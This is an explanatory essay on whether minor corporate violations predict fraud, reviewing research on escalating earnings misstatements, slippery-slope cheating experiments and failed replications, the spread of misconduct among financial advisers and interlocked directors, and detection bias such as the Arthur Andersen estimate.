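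The same reasoning probably applies to violations, although this is an inference from the evidence on incidents. A late test of a methane alarm could leave miners without a working alarm, while a late staffing return would put nobody in danger, yet both may look like paperwork failures and draw a small fine. Citations for missing safety tests therefore deserve attention even when the penalty is small, but most purely administrative citations should count for little unless they are part of a wider pattern.

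Self-reported violations need particularly careful interpretation. *Pinpointing Persistent Polluters* cites a 2006 study by Stretesky, which found that larger US companies were more likely to report their own environmental violations, and that self-reported violations were generally less serious. A company may therefore have a long list of minor violations because it looks for them and reports them. If regulators punish every reported near miss, mine operators may report fewer roof falls without preventing any.

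## Escalation from small wrongs to fraud

According to the escalation explanation, a small wrong helps to cause a large one. This is a stronger claim than saying that a small wrong, such as a late report or an unguarded machine, may reveal a weakness in a company without making it worse. The best case for escalation comes from accounting, where overstating one quarter's profit reduces the next quarter's profit.

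### Borrowing from the next quarter

Suppose a company earns $9.5 million every quarter, and analysts forecast $10 million for the first. The finance chief meets the forecast by recording $0.5 million of profit from second-quarter sales in the first quarter.

The company can't count those sales again, so it has only $9.0 million left to report in the second quarter. Analysts, encouraged by the first quarter's results, now expect $10.2 million. The finance chief has to bring forward $1.2 million this time. The table continues the example for a year, in millions of dollars.

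| Quarter | Profit earned | Left after earlier borrowing | Forecast | Brought forward from next quarter | Miss if the borrowing stops now |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 3 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 30% |

The amount brought forward is the running total of the gaps between forecast and earned profit (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.1 = 3.2). It would grow even if the forecast stayed at $10 million, though only by $0.5 million a quarter.

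The consequences of stopping also get worse. In the first quarter, the company could have missed its forecast by 5% and disappointed some investors. By the fourth, it would have to report 30% less than the forecast, and a full explanation would mean admitting that three sets of accounts were false. It may eventually run out of real sales to bring forward, and then the finance chief can meet the forecast only by inventing sales.

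A good quarter can end the process. If the company had earned $10.7 million in the second quarter, it could have repaid the $0.5 million and still reported the expected $10.2 million. A finance chief who expects such a quarter may think of the first step as a harmless matter of timing.

All of this can happen without the finance chief becoming less honest. Even if they feel as guilty in December as in March, the gap is larger by then and confessing would be more painful.

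### Misstatements at 49 companies

In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2012) looked for this pattern at 49 US companies that were the subject of SEC enforcement releases between 1996 and 2003. They read all the releases and sorted the cases by motive.

In 13 cases, about a quarter, the SEC alleged that the main motive was personal gain, and it made at least one executive give up trading profits, bonuses or other pay. Schrand and Zechman call these cases "frauds" because such evidence would support a legal claim of intent to deceive. In a 2011 summary, they put Adelphia, Enron, HealthSouth and Tyco in this group.

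The other 36 cases were classed as "misreporting". The main motive in 26 of them was to meet a target, such as an internal budget or a Wall Street forecast. In another six, it was to raise the share price before the company sought new financing. At least one executive went to jail in over 45% of the fraud cases, compared with 14% of the misreporting cases.

Schrand and Zechman argue that three-quarters of the misreporting cases began with optimism. A manager either made an honest estimate that turned out too high, or knowingly overstated profit a little in the belief that later profits would cover it. The researchers state that the misstatements the SEC alleged were intentional, and only the first step may have been innocent.

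To test for optimism, the researchers matched each misreporting company with one of similar size in the same industry. In the first year of misstatement, the typical misreporting company's true profit fell by 38%, and the typical matched company's profit fell by 31%. The two groups had similarly bad years, so unusually bad luck does not explain why one group misreported. The misreporting companies' accounts were too optimistic, but this doesn't show that the managers believed them, because managers who knew the figures were false would have produced the same pattern.

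The median misstatement grew by 18% in the second year and by another 26% in the third, although few cases lasted that long. This fits the invented example. But the sample contains only companies the SEC caught, and a growing misstatement is probably easier to catch than one that a good year wiped out. The study therefore can't show how often a small overstatement leads to a large one.

In the 13 frauds, by contrast, the misstatements did not grow steadily, and they continued after the companies' real performance had begun to recover. Executives who only wanted to cover a temporary gap could have started to reverse the misstatements then. The best-known scandals in this sample fit the theory worse than the lesser cases do, although writers on escalation often use Enron and Tyco as examples.

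### Overconfident executives

Schrand and Zechman suggest that overconfident executives are more likely to take the first step toward fraud because they expect the next quarter's results to make up the shortfall. They acknowledge that their evidence from the 36 misreporting companies is mixed.

The accused executives at these companies had smaller bonuses than those at the matched companies. In some economic models, a mildly overconfident manager needs less performance pay because he already expects his efforts to succeed. The misreporting companies had also been hiring faster. Their typical workforce grew by 28% in the year before the misstatement, compared with 11% at the matched companies. However, the misreporting companies tended to be younger, and young companies often hire fast and pay less. The executives' salaries were lower too, which the theory does not specifically predict.

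Other signs gave little support to the overconfidence explanation. The two groups of executives did not clearly differ in age or sex, and education only helped a little in telling them apart. The accused executives had spent less time at their companies, although the researchers had expected long service to go with overconfidence.

Two larger samples gave better results. Among 92 computer hardware and software companies, the SEC was more likely to have taken action where the chief executive scored high for overconfidence. The score was based on how much more the chief executive earned than the next-highest-paid executive, and one version also counted the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report. Only eight of the companies had faced SEC action, so a few unusual chief executives could have strongly affected the result. In the second sample, which covered all industries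 from 1989 to 2001, SEC action was again more likely at companies with more overconfident executives. Overconfidence there was measured by how executives handled their stock options and by their investment and financing decisions. Both tests combined fraud with misreporting, so neither can show that overconfidence leads specifically to escalation.

If the theory is right, a lasting character trait affects who makes the first overstatement, and the need to cover it up leads to the later ones.

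### Cheating in small steps

Researchers can't run an experiment in which randomly selected companies misstate their profits, but psychologists can randomly choose who gets an early chance to cheat.

In *The slippery slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues compared a group whose temptation to cheat grew gradually over three rounds of problem-solving with a group that faced a large temptation only in the last round. According to the researchers, quoted by Big Think, half of the gradual group cheated for $0.25 per problem in the first round, and 60% cheated for $2.50 in the last. Only about 30% of the other group, who could not cheat in the first two rounds, cheated in the last.

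The gap of 30 percentage points is large, and it is the most direct evidence here that an early small wrong can lead to a bigger one. But the gradual group also had two rounds to learn how to cheat and to see that nobody stopped them. Escalation that comes from learning that cheating is safe would depend more on weak enforcement than on any change in a person's standards.

The researchers favour moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why a wrong act is acceptable, as the explanation. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) reports that participants who faced gradual change made more such excuses just before the last set of opportunities to cheat, and that those who made more excuses cheated more. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that in another of the experiments the team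 prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes shortly beforehand.

Reeck and Ariely also describe a brain-imaging study by Garrett and colleagues (2016), who gave people a series of opportunities to be dishonest in random order rather than steadily raising the temptation. Over the series, people's lies grew larger and the response fell in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in processing emotion. One interpretation is that lying becomes less upsetting with practice, which would make the next lie easier.

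This is weaker evidence of causation than the Welsh experiment. Brain responses to many things decline with repetition, and a signal can fall as lies grow without causing them to grow. The researchers also did not assign some people to lie first and others to stay honest. Dishonesty can also grow for other reasons. In a 2015 study by Effron and colleagues, which Reeck and Ariely summarise, people cheated more when they thought it was their last chance, apparently because they would regret missing it.

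In their own experiments, Reeck and Ariely tested whether some people end up cheating all the time. Participants saw dots on a screen and reported which side had more, but one answer paid ten times as much as the other whether or not it was true. The researchers counted a participant as a continuous cheater if he or she gave only the high-paying answer in the last tenth of the trials where it was false and in any trials between those.

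| Experiment | Participants | Continuous cheaters at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 36 | 53% |
| Second | 78 | 19% |
| Third, shown their earnings so far | 40 | 45% |
| Third, shown a count of their own answers | 39 | 10% |

"Continuous" is a strong word for this measure, because the second experiment had only 40 trials in which the high-paying answer was false, and four such answers near the end could be enough to count as continuous cheating. Some people also cheated continuously from the first trial, which isn't escalation. The third experiment is more useful because it randomly assigned the display each person saw. Reminding people of their own answers made them much less likely to end up cheating continuously. A finance chief who had to show the board a running total of profit brought forward might also find it harder to continue, though a computer task for small payments is very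 different from managing a company's accounts.

### Observers who miss gradual change

Misconduct at a company can usually escalate only if an auditor fails to stop it. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested whether people in that position overlook wrongdoing that grows slowly. Their 76 participants saw photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected estimates of the amount. They received 4% of each estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found the estimate was off by more than 10%.

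For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds, but the gradual group approved 52% of them and the other group 24%. In a second experiment with 74 people, the approval rates were 43% and 12%. When those participants then made their own estimates of the jar's contents, the gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the other group $10.23.

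These results, which would explain why auditors approve accounts that get slightly worse each year, no longer provide good support for the idea. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe who handled their data, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study. It did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He added that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data. FORRT's online catalogue of replications, in its section on the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, likewise lists one failed attempt to replicate the paper and no successful ones.

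### Retractions and doubts in dishonesty research

Bazerman had reasons to check the work again. In 2012, he, Gino, Dan Ariely and others had claimed in a paper that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included five of the original authors, could not reproduce the result in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after evidence emerged that someone had fabricated much of its car-insurance data.

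A second set of concerns involved Gino, whom the scientists behind the blog Data Colada accused of falsifying data in four studies, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). One of those studies was part of the same 2012 paper. Harvard's internal report concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers, according to The Atlantic. Gino denies any wrongdoing. The 2009 paper on gradual change was not one of the four papers.

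Neither Gino nor Ariely was an author of the Welsh paper, so the allegations against them give no reason to distrust its data. Ariely co-wrote the brain-imaging study and, with Reeck, the 2025 paper. He had supplied the insurance data for the retracted paper and has denied fabricating them. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* treats the allegations as a serious concern for the field. They are a good reason for independent teams to repeat his later studies, but they aren't evidence that those studies are wrong. Reeck and Ariely have made the data and analysis code for their first three experiments available.

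As of 2026, the Welsh experiments are the best laboratory evidence for escalation, the brain-imaging result is suggestive, and the claim about observers has failed its replication. A related idea, that people's memories of their own unethical acts fade and so leave them free to repeat those acts, failed both replications listed in FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*.

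### Sudden corruption and moral cleansing

In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs describes four experiments whose results contradict the idea that people slide gradually into corruption. People were more likely to act corruptly when the opportunity came abruptly. This may be because a person must overcome their scruples only once for a single large bribe, but repeatedly for a series of small ones.

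The accounting mechanism could still be right despite this result. A laboratory participant can stop cheating after any round and lose only the next payment, but the finance chief in the invented example would lose more by stopping. For the same reason, the laboratory studies that support escalation don't test the part of the theory that matters most in accounting, which is how people act when stopping would bring larger losses.

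People may also react to a lapse by behaving better, which psychologists call moral cleansing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* describes the evidence for a slippery slope as mixed, because after a small lapse some people go on to worse acts and others compensate with good deeds. If both reactions are common, a first offence could strongly affect individuals and still predict little on average.

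The evidence for cleansing also has problems. In three famous studies, Zhong and Liljenquist (2006) reported that people who felt morally threatened thought more readily of words about cleaning, found cleaning products more attractive and were more likely to take an antiseptic wipe. *A replication failure*, a teaching page on this "Lady Macbeth effect", uses the work as an example of a result that did not replicate. That doesn't refute the broader idea that people try to make amends after doing wrong, because the studies measured interest in physical cleaning.

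Reeck and Ariely's second experiment is a small but more direct test of cleansing. After the first paid round, participants could choose equal pay for both answers in the next one, which removed the temptation to lie but cost even an honest person about 70 cents. If wrongdoers generally wanted to make amends, the cheaters should have been keen to accept. Only five of the 15 continuous cheaters (33%) did so, compared with 68% of those who had been fairly honest. With so few cheaters, the result is weak evidence against cleansing, but it does show that some cheaters will give up a chance to cheat if somebody interrupts them and offers a choice.

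### When a small overstatement grows

Most small earnings management probably never turns into fraud. Kedia and colleagues estimated a yearly rate of 0.44% for misreporting that led to SEC enforcement. Suppose that 10% of companies (an invented figure) slightly overstate their profits in a given year, and that every SEC case grows out of such an overstatement. About 4% of the overstatements would then lead to an SEC case. If the SEC caught only a third of the serious cases, about 13% of the overstatements would become serious. Even on these assumptions, which favour escalation, the great majority would not become serious.

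Small overstatements are most likely to grow when they create a shortfall that the manager must later hide. Recording a sale early does this because it takes revenue from the next quarter. Recurring targets add to the problem, since a manager who faces a new forecast every three months has little time to make up the shortfall. The 26 misreporting cases in which the main motive was to meet a target fit this description well, although Schrand and Zechman did not measure how common such pressure was at companies that stayed honest.

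Weak outside review should also matter, because a misstatement can grow only while auditors and directors fail to stop it. The direct evidence is thin. Schrand and Zechman found no significant differences between the misreporting and matched companies in board size, board composition or large shareholdings. However, the outside directors at the misreporting companies sat on more other boards, which may have left them less time for each. With only 36 companies and crude measures of oversight, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

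Many of the minor violations in the earlier studies don't meet these conditions. A speeding ticket doesn't leave a chief executive with a shortfall to hide, and a late safety report doesn't force a company to falsify its profits. Escalation is therefore a poor explanation for most links between violations in different domains. It is more plausible where the larger breach helps conceal the smaller one. A plant manager who skips a safety test and signs the form anyway may have to falsify the next form too, because an honest result could expose the first lie.

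Where such a debt exists, it is best to intervene early. In the invented example, correcting the overstatement in the second quarter would mean missing the forecast by 12%, compared with 30% in the fourth. Regulators could encourage early corrections by treating them leniently, but this would also make the first overstatement less risky.

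## The spread of misconduct through coworkers and shared directors

Minor misconduct may also change how other people behave. Suppose a new financial adviser watches a colleague talk a retired client into a risky fund that pays a high commission. The client complains and the firm pays a settlement, but the colleague keeps his job and his bonus. The new adviser has now learned how to make such a sale, that people at her branch make such sales, and that the punishment is mild. If she later does the same, her colleague's record will have been a warning sign while her own was still clean.

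Misconduct seems to have spread similarly after the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was expelled from the industry. *Is Fraud Contagious?*, a working paper by Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), reports that many of the brokerage's advisers moved to other firms, where their new coworkers soon began to commit similar frauds.

Clusters of misconduct among coworkers don't prove that misconduct spreads. An adviser who wants to cheat may look for a firm that tolerates cheating, so dishonest people can end up as colleagues without influencing each other. Colleagues also share sales targets, supervisors and local clients, any of which could lead several of them to the same offence.

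Honest advisers add to this sorting by leaving firms where misconduct occurs. *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers’ Decisions* (Gelman and Shoham, 2026) followed US advisers from 2004 to 2019. About 17.8% of advisers with clean records left their firm in the year after misconduct there, compared with 15.3% otherwise, and those who left tended to move to firms with less misconduct. Advisers who already had a record barely reacted. The share of offenders at a firm can therefore rise after a scandal even if nobody who stays behaves any worse.

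### Mergers between advisory firms

Dimmock and colleagues studied 483 mergers between advisory firms from 1999 to 2011. Because the advisers had not chosen their new coworkers, the researchers could separate coworkers' influence from the tendency of similar people to work together.

Suppose one firm buys another, and both have branches in Atlanta and Boston. Some of the purchased firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, but none of its Boston advisers do. After the merger, the two firms' branches in each city combine. If misconduct spreads, the buyer's original Atlanta advisers should now commit more of it than its original Boston advisers. The firms may have merged for reasons connected with misconduct, but those reasons would affect both cities, so they can't easily explain a difference between them.

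The researchers counted customer complaints, excluding those that customers withdrew or arbitrators dismissed. Few of the alleged offences were minor, since most complaints were about unsuitable advice, unauthorised trading, excessive trading or misleading statements. About 1.8% of advisers had such a complaint in the three years after a merger.

In their published article, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) found that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new coworkers had a history of it. In the working paper, which gives most of the detailed figures, the increase was 38%. A 37% increase would raise a three-year risk of 1.6% to about 2.2%, or six more offenders for every 1,000 advisers.

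Chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers randomly reassigned each adviser to a branch of the same firm 5,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. None of these estimates was half as large as the original estimate.

Weak controls at the branches the newcomers join are a more serious alternative explanation. Advisers from the purchased firm usually move into the buyer's branches, where they may face laxer rules as well as new coworkers. The buyer's own advisers mostly keep their old rules, yet the effect was about as large for them. Only 0.5% of the buyer's advisers left the firm around the merger, so the departure of honest advisers can't explain much of the increase in that group either.

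Supervisors could still account for part of the effect. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter found in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* that individual supervisors explain as much of the variation in branch misconduct as firms do. Dimmock and colleagues got almost the same estimate when they excluded supervisors from the sample, and when they controlled for supervisors who had committed misconduct. But these checks would miss a lax supervisor with a clean record.

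The effect appeared stronger when a newcomer with a record was within five years of the adviser's age or shared the adviser's ethnicity. Both differences were significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. The ethnicity measure was also crude, because the researchers inferred ethnicity from surnames and classed about 90% of the advisers as white. Gerken told the Gatton College of Business and Economics that the effect was still significant between coworkers of different ethnicities, so similarity may strengthen the influence but is not necessary for it.

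*Misconduct Synergies*, by Tookes and Yimfor (2025), found that new misconduct disclosures fell by 28% to 37% after mergers in the investment advisory industry, partly because employees of the purchased firms who had bad records left. This finding is compatible with the results of Dimmock and colleagues, who compared branches of the same firm with each other, because a fall across the whole firm would not show up in that comparison. Many of the employees who left stayed in the industry, so some of the misconduct may have moved to other firms, along with any influence on new colleagues.

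In *Viral actions*, McQuater reports that the 37% increase implies a "social multiplier" of 1.59, meaning that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among colleagues. This figure appears to come from dividing 1 by 1 − 0.37, as if each case directly caused 0.37 more. But the 37% is an increase in a small probability, not a number of cases. The merged branches had about 26 advisers on average. If the risk rose by 0.6 percentage points for 15 of them, that would add about 0.09 cases in three years. The multiplier therefore probably exaggerates the spread at a typical branch.

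In one common form of restaurant theft, a server reprints a bill that a customer has already paid, leaves out an item and keeps the difference. Olin Business School's *Olin research* (2019) describes a study in which new workers exposed to stealing coworkers in their first five months were likely to become habitual thieves. This supports the idea that petty violations spread, but it does not show that one person's petty theft leads a colleague to commit a serious crime.

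### Directors who sit on two boards

Many directors sit on several boards, so they could carry accounting practices from one company to another. *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion* (Chiu, Teoh and Tian, 2010) tested this on large US companies. The detailed figures come from this working paper, and the version published in 2013 has the same main conclusions.

The researchers started with a US government list of companies that had restated their accounts between 1997 and mid-2002. They searched news reports and company filings to find the year each misstatement began. This gave them 118 cases among 8,145 firm-years. They counted a company as exposed if it shared a director with another company that had begun misstating its accounts in the same year or the previous two.

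With other characteristics held at typical values, an exposed company had a 1.96% chance of starting to misstate its accounts in a given year, compared with 0.98% for other companies. Restatements include honest mistakes, but the published version, *Board interlocks and earnings management contagion*, reports that irregularities spread more strongly than errors, as one would expect if directors were passing on deliberate practices.

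The link was strongest for directors with authority over the accounts. The odds ratios in the table compare companies exposed through a director in each role with unexposed companies. They were calculated from the working paper's coefficients.

| Shared director's role at the exposed company | Odds ratio for starting to misstate | p-value for the role's additional effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chair of the audit committee | 6.3 | 0.02 |
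| Chair of the board | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| Chief executive | 3.5 | 0.22 |
| Member of the audit committee | 2.8 | 0.10 |

The odds ratios for links through directors without the role in question were between 1.5 and 1.9. Chiu and colleagues conclude that audit committee members and chairs strengthen the contagion but chief executives do not. The result for audit committee chairs is fairly convincing, but the contrast with chief executives is unconvincing because the estimated additional effect for chief executives was almost the same as for ordinary audit committee members, only less precise.

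A careless director might also fail to stop misstatements at both companies, without either company influencing the other. Chiu and colleagues found that the effect was no stronger when the director had recently joined from a misstating company, which counts against the idea that companies hire such directors to manipulate their accounts. The link also held between companies in different industries.

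Their strictest test examined whether the timing of the exposure mattered, or only having a director linked to a misstating company at some point. The odds ratio for exposure fell only from 2.0 to 1.9, but the p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.12. The evidence is therefore compatible with contagion, but it can't firmly distinguish contagion from the effect of a director who is lax at every company they serve.

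The way misstatements are discovered could also create a link between companies that share directors. When one company restates its accounts, its directors may look more closely at the other companies they serve and find old misstatements there. Tracing each misstatement to the year it began does not remove this problem, because the study could count only misstatements that somebody later corrected.

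### Whether good conduct spreads too

Evidence from boards suggests that good conduct can spread too. In the 2010 paper, each additional link to another board lowered the odds of misstatement by about 4.5% after the researchers accounted for links to misstating companies. This result was significant only at the 10% level, and well-connected boards may simply have more experienced directors. The published version also reports that companies were less likely to manage earnings if they shared a director with a company that did not.

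Shared directors may also spread discipline. In a proxy contest, dissident shareholders try to win board seats in a shareholder vote. Zhang (2021), in *Directors’ career concerns*, studied other companies that shared a director with the target of such a contest. These companies engaged in less earnings management in the following year, particularly if the shared director was younger or up for election. Directors apparently become stricter on their other boards when they see that shareholders might remove them.

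Whether good or bad conduct spreads may also depend on which company has the higher status. Jiang and Zhao (2020), in *Financial fraud contagion through board interlocks*, identify the difference in status between the linked companies as an important influence.

Dimmock and colleagues found no significant evidence that good conduct spreads among financial advisers. Gerken told Ben-Achour (2018), in *How one shady employee can poison the workplace*, that bad employees in a good environment "kind of keep their stripes". But the study may have missed a modest effect, because only about 1% of advisers had committed misconduct in the three years before a merger, which left few offenders who could improve.

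### Techniques, norms and expected penalties

Misconduct could spread because people learn how to do it. The frauds that followed the Stratton Oakmont advisers to other firms resembled Stratton Oakmont's own, which suggests that the advisers taught a method. The best evidence from boards is in *Audit Committee Interlocks and the Contagion of Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management* (Dharwadkar, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), which found that shared audit committee members helped companies change how they managed earnings. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US accounting law in 2002, many companies stopped managing earnings through accounting estimates and began to do it through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to raise the year's profit.

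Colleagues might instead change a person's sense of what is normal. This would explain why influence seems stronger between similar people, and why larger branches appeared to affect smaller ones more than the reverse (also significant only at the 10% level). Gerken doubts that norms are the main channel, because people who conform should copy good behaviour as readily as bad. He argues that most advisers already expect their colleagues to be honest, so one more honest colleague teaches them little, whereas an offender makes them reconsider the risks and rewards of cheating. His argument relies on the failure to find that good conduct spreads among advisers, but the board studies suggest that good conduct can spread.

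The third possibility is that people come to expect a lighter penalty. Gerken gives the example of an adviser who sees a colleague earn a bonus through aggressive selling, or receive only a mild punishment. Zhang's results also fit this explanation, since directors became stricter when the threat to their own careers became more obvious. A direct test would compare advisers whose new coworkers had lost their jobs or paid heavy fines for past misconduct with advisers whose new coworkers had received light penalties. Misconduct should spread less in the first group if expected penalties matter, but punishment would make little difference if technique matters more, because a fined adviser still knows how to run the scheme.

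### Using the records of associates in a forecast

The merger study controlled for each adviser's own past misconduct, so coworkers' records add information, but much less than the adviser's own record. Of the advisers with misconduct in the three years before a merger, 15.2% committed misconduct in the three years after, about nine times the 1.65% rate among the others. New coworkers with a history of misconduct raised an adviser's risk by little more than a third. Coworkers' records are most useful for new advisers, who have had no time to build a record of their own.

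Coworkers' misconduct can help forecast an adviser's own, whether colleagues influence each other or merely resemble each other. Advisers whose original coworkers had committed misconduct were 1.1 percentage points more likely than others to commit it after the merger. This raw difference is larger than the roughly 0.6 points that new coworkers seem to cause, because it also reflects similar advisers ending up at the same firms and working under the same conditions.

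Of the companies that began misstating their accounts, 28.8% had a link to another misstating company, compared with 18.7% of other companies, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A link would raise the probability that a company begins misstating its accounts in a given year from 1.4% to about 2.2%, so an auditor who investigated every linked company would find no new misstatement in about 98 cases out of 100. The link was still informative after Chiu and colleagues controlled for the F-score, a measure of fraud risk.

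Associates' records are therefore more useful for deciding where to look first than for judging any one person or company. The merger results also suggest that when FINRA counts a firm's brokers from expelled firms, it should check whether they work at the same branch, since a firm-wide count can look harmless even when most of them are at one branch.

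## Whether repeat offending reflects closer scrutiny

When FINRA's staff review a brokerage because its brokers have long records, they are likely to find violations that nobody would have noticed at another firm. The brokerage's record then grows longer, even if its brokers behave no worse than brokers elsewhere. Other authorities concentrate on known offenders too. The mine-safety regulator MSHA searches mines' records for patterns of violations, and Simpson, Garner and Gibbs found that companies with the worst environmental records faced more inspections. Reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers also have reasons to look again at a company that has been in trouble before.

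A sceptic can therefore accept every correlation in the earlier studies and still deny that offenders differ from anyone else. On this view, most companies break rules, and those that get a record are mainly unlucky. The record brings inspectors, who find further violations. Companies with a minor violation on record would therefore be caught for fraud more often than other companies, even if they committed it no more often.

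Closer scrutiny can also precede the first offence. Agencies and newspapers pay more attention to large, well-known companies than to obscure ones, so they discover a larger share of the well-known companies' late reports and fraud.

### The detection formula

The sceptic's argument rests on a simple formula:

recorded rate = true rate × probability of detection

Suppose that 10% of companies commit fraud in a given period, whether or not they have a record. Regulators watch the companies with records and catch 60% of their frauds, but catch only 20% of the frauds at other companies.

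| | Watched companies, with a record | Unwatched companies, no record |
|---|---:|---:|
| True rate of fraud | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of detection | 60% | 20% |
| Recorded rate of fraud | 6% | 2% |

An observer who saw only the recorded frauds would calculate a relative risk of 3, although the two groups behave identically.

When the true rates are equal, the apparent relative risk is simply one detection probability divided by the other. Detection can't exceed 100%, so there is a limit to what scrutiny alone can do. In this example it could raise the apparent relative risk to five at most (100 ÷ 20). If half of the frauds at unwatched companies came to light, the limit would be two. The strength of the sceptic's case therefore depends on how much misconduct normally stays hidden. (The formula ignores false accusations. If regulators also penalize innocent companies that they distrust,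 the bias could exceed the limit.)

### When scrutiny hides a real difference

Closer scrutiny can also make a record look less informative than it is, because people who know that a regulator is watching may behave better. Suppose that 20% of companies with records would commit fraud if regulators treated all companies alike, compared with 10% of other companies. Regulators watch the companies with records more closely, which deters three-quarters of their frauds and lowers their rate to 5%. If regulators catch 40% of the remaining frauds and 20% of the frauds at other companies, the recorded rate is 2% in both groups. A record then appears to predict nothing, even though the fraud rate at companies with records would return to 20% if regulators stopped watching them more closely.

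There is some evidence that scrutiny deters misconduct. *Illegal insider trading* separately estimated the commission and detection of insider trading and found that recent SEC enforcement had a deterrent effect. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy also found that companies under independent monitors had fewer violations until the monitors left.

Fang, Li and colleagues argue in an early version of *Everlasting Fraud* (2024) that firms can be more aggressive when regulators concentrate their resources on other firms. That would raise the true rate of fraud in the comparison group and further shrink the measured difference.

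Missed minor violations also make minor misconduct look less predictive than it is, because a company without a record may only have avoided getting caught. Suppose that half of 1,000 companies break minor rules, and that 4% of these later commit a serious violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Inspectors catch a random fifth of the minor offenders. The 100 companies with records then have a 4% rate of serious violations. The other 900 include 400 minor offenders whom nobody caught, so their rate is 2.3%. Companies with records therefore appear 1.7 times as likely to commit a serious violation as those without, although companies that break minor rules are actually four times as likely to do so as those that don't.

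### Arthur Andersen's clients

Both distortions depend on the probability of detection, which researchers usually can't observe. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US accounting firms, gave them an unusual chance to estimate it. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke late that year, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to search the old accounts for fraud. Journalists were also looking for similar frauds, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

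Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. When the misconduct began, nobody could have foreseen the extra scrutiny that former Andersen clients would face, so the comparison separates the effect of scrutiny on detection from its effect on deterrence.

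The researchers assumed that Andersen's clients had been as honest as other companies, and that all of the clients' misconduct came out after the scandal. If so, the share of misconduct that normally comes out equals the recorded rate at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's clients.

| Measure of misconduct | Cases in both groups | Estimated share that normally surfaces |
|---|---:|---:|
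| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases (AAERs) | 59 | 52% |

Dyck, Morse and Zingales trusted the first two estimates most, because new auditors are better placed to find accounting problems than other misconduct, such as price-fixing. Combining the two gave a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They concluded that about 10% of large US companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005, and that most of it went undetected.

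The first assumption seems reasonable. Andersen's clients did not appear less honest than other companies on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk from before the scandal. From 2004 to 2006, after most of the attention had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of recorded misconduct.

The second assumption is less secure, because some misconduct at Andersen's clients probably stayed hidden. If so, less than 33% normally surfaces. But the 33% estimate could also be too low. New auditors had little reason not to blame a disgraced predecessor, so some may have insisted on restating accounts that were merely debatable.

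This is the best evidence that repeat offending reflects closer scrutiny. Extra attention alone seems to have roughly tripled the recorded rate of accounting problems, as in the invented example. However, Andersen's clients faced extraordinary suspicion, more than a small fine for a late report would be likely to attract.

Davidson and colleagues found that the hazard of fraud was about 2.2 times as high at companies whose chief executive had a private record. For scrutiny alone to produce that ratio, the detection rate would have to rise from the estimated 33% to about 73% at those companies. That is hard to believe, because the SEC probably would not have known about a chief executive's old speeding or drug conviction.

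Financial advisers with past misconduct had six to seven times the yearly risk of those without. If a third of misconduct is normally detected, closer scrutiny could at most triple the recorded rate, so it could not explain the whole gap. But the one-third figure is the Andersen estimate for large companies' accounts, and misconduct by advisers may surface less often. If only one in ten offences by advisers with clean records came to light, closer scrutiny of repeat offenders could in principle explain the whole gap.

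Detection also depends on a company's size. Only an estimated 29% of securities fraud at smaller listed companies came to light, probably because lawyers gain less from suing them. Research found a similar pattern in stock-option backdating, in which companies pretend to have granted options on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. Researchers can identify likely cases from public data. Of the companies that were 95% likely to have misstated their earnings this way, only 11.5% later restated them. Those that did were larger and faced a higher risk of lawsuits than those that did not. Company size could therefore produce a correlation between detected minor and serious violations even if large and small companies were equally honest.

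### Misconduct recorded inside companies

A company's own files record much misconduct that never reaches a regulator. Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, examined the confidential records of several large multinational firms and found that each firm's own investigators had substantiated, on average, more than two cases of misconduct a week. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, public enforcement data would suggest about one case per firm every four years and four months.

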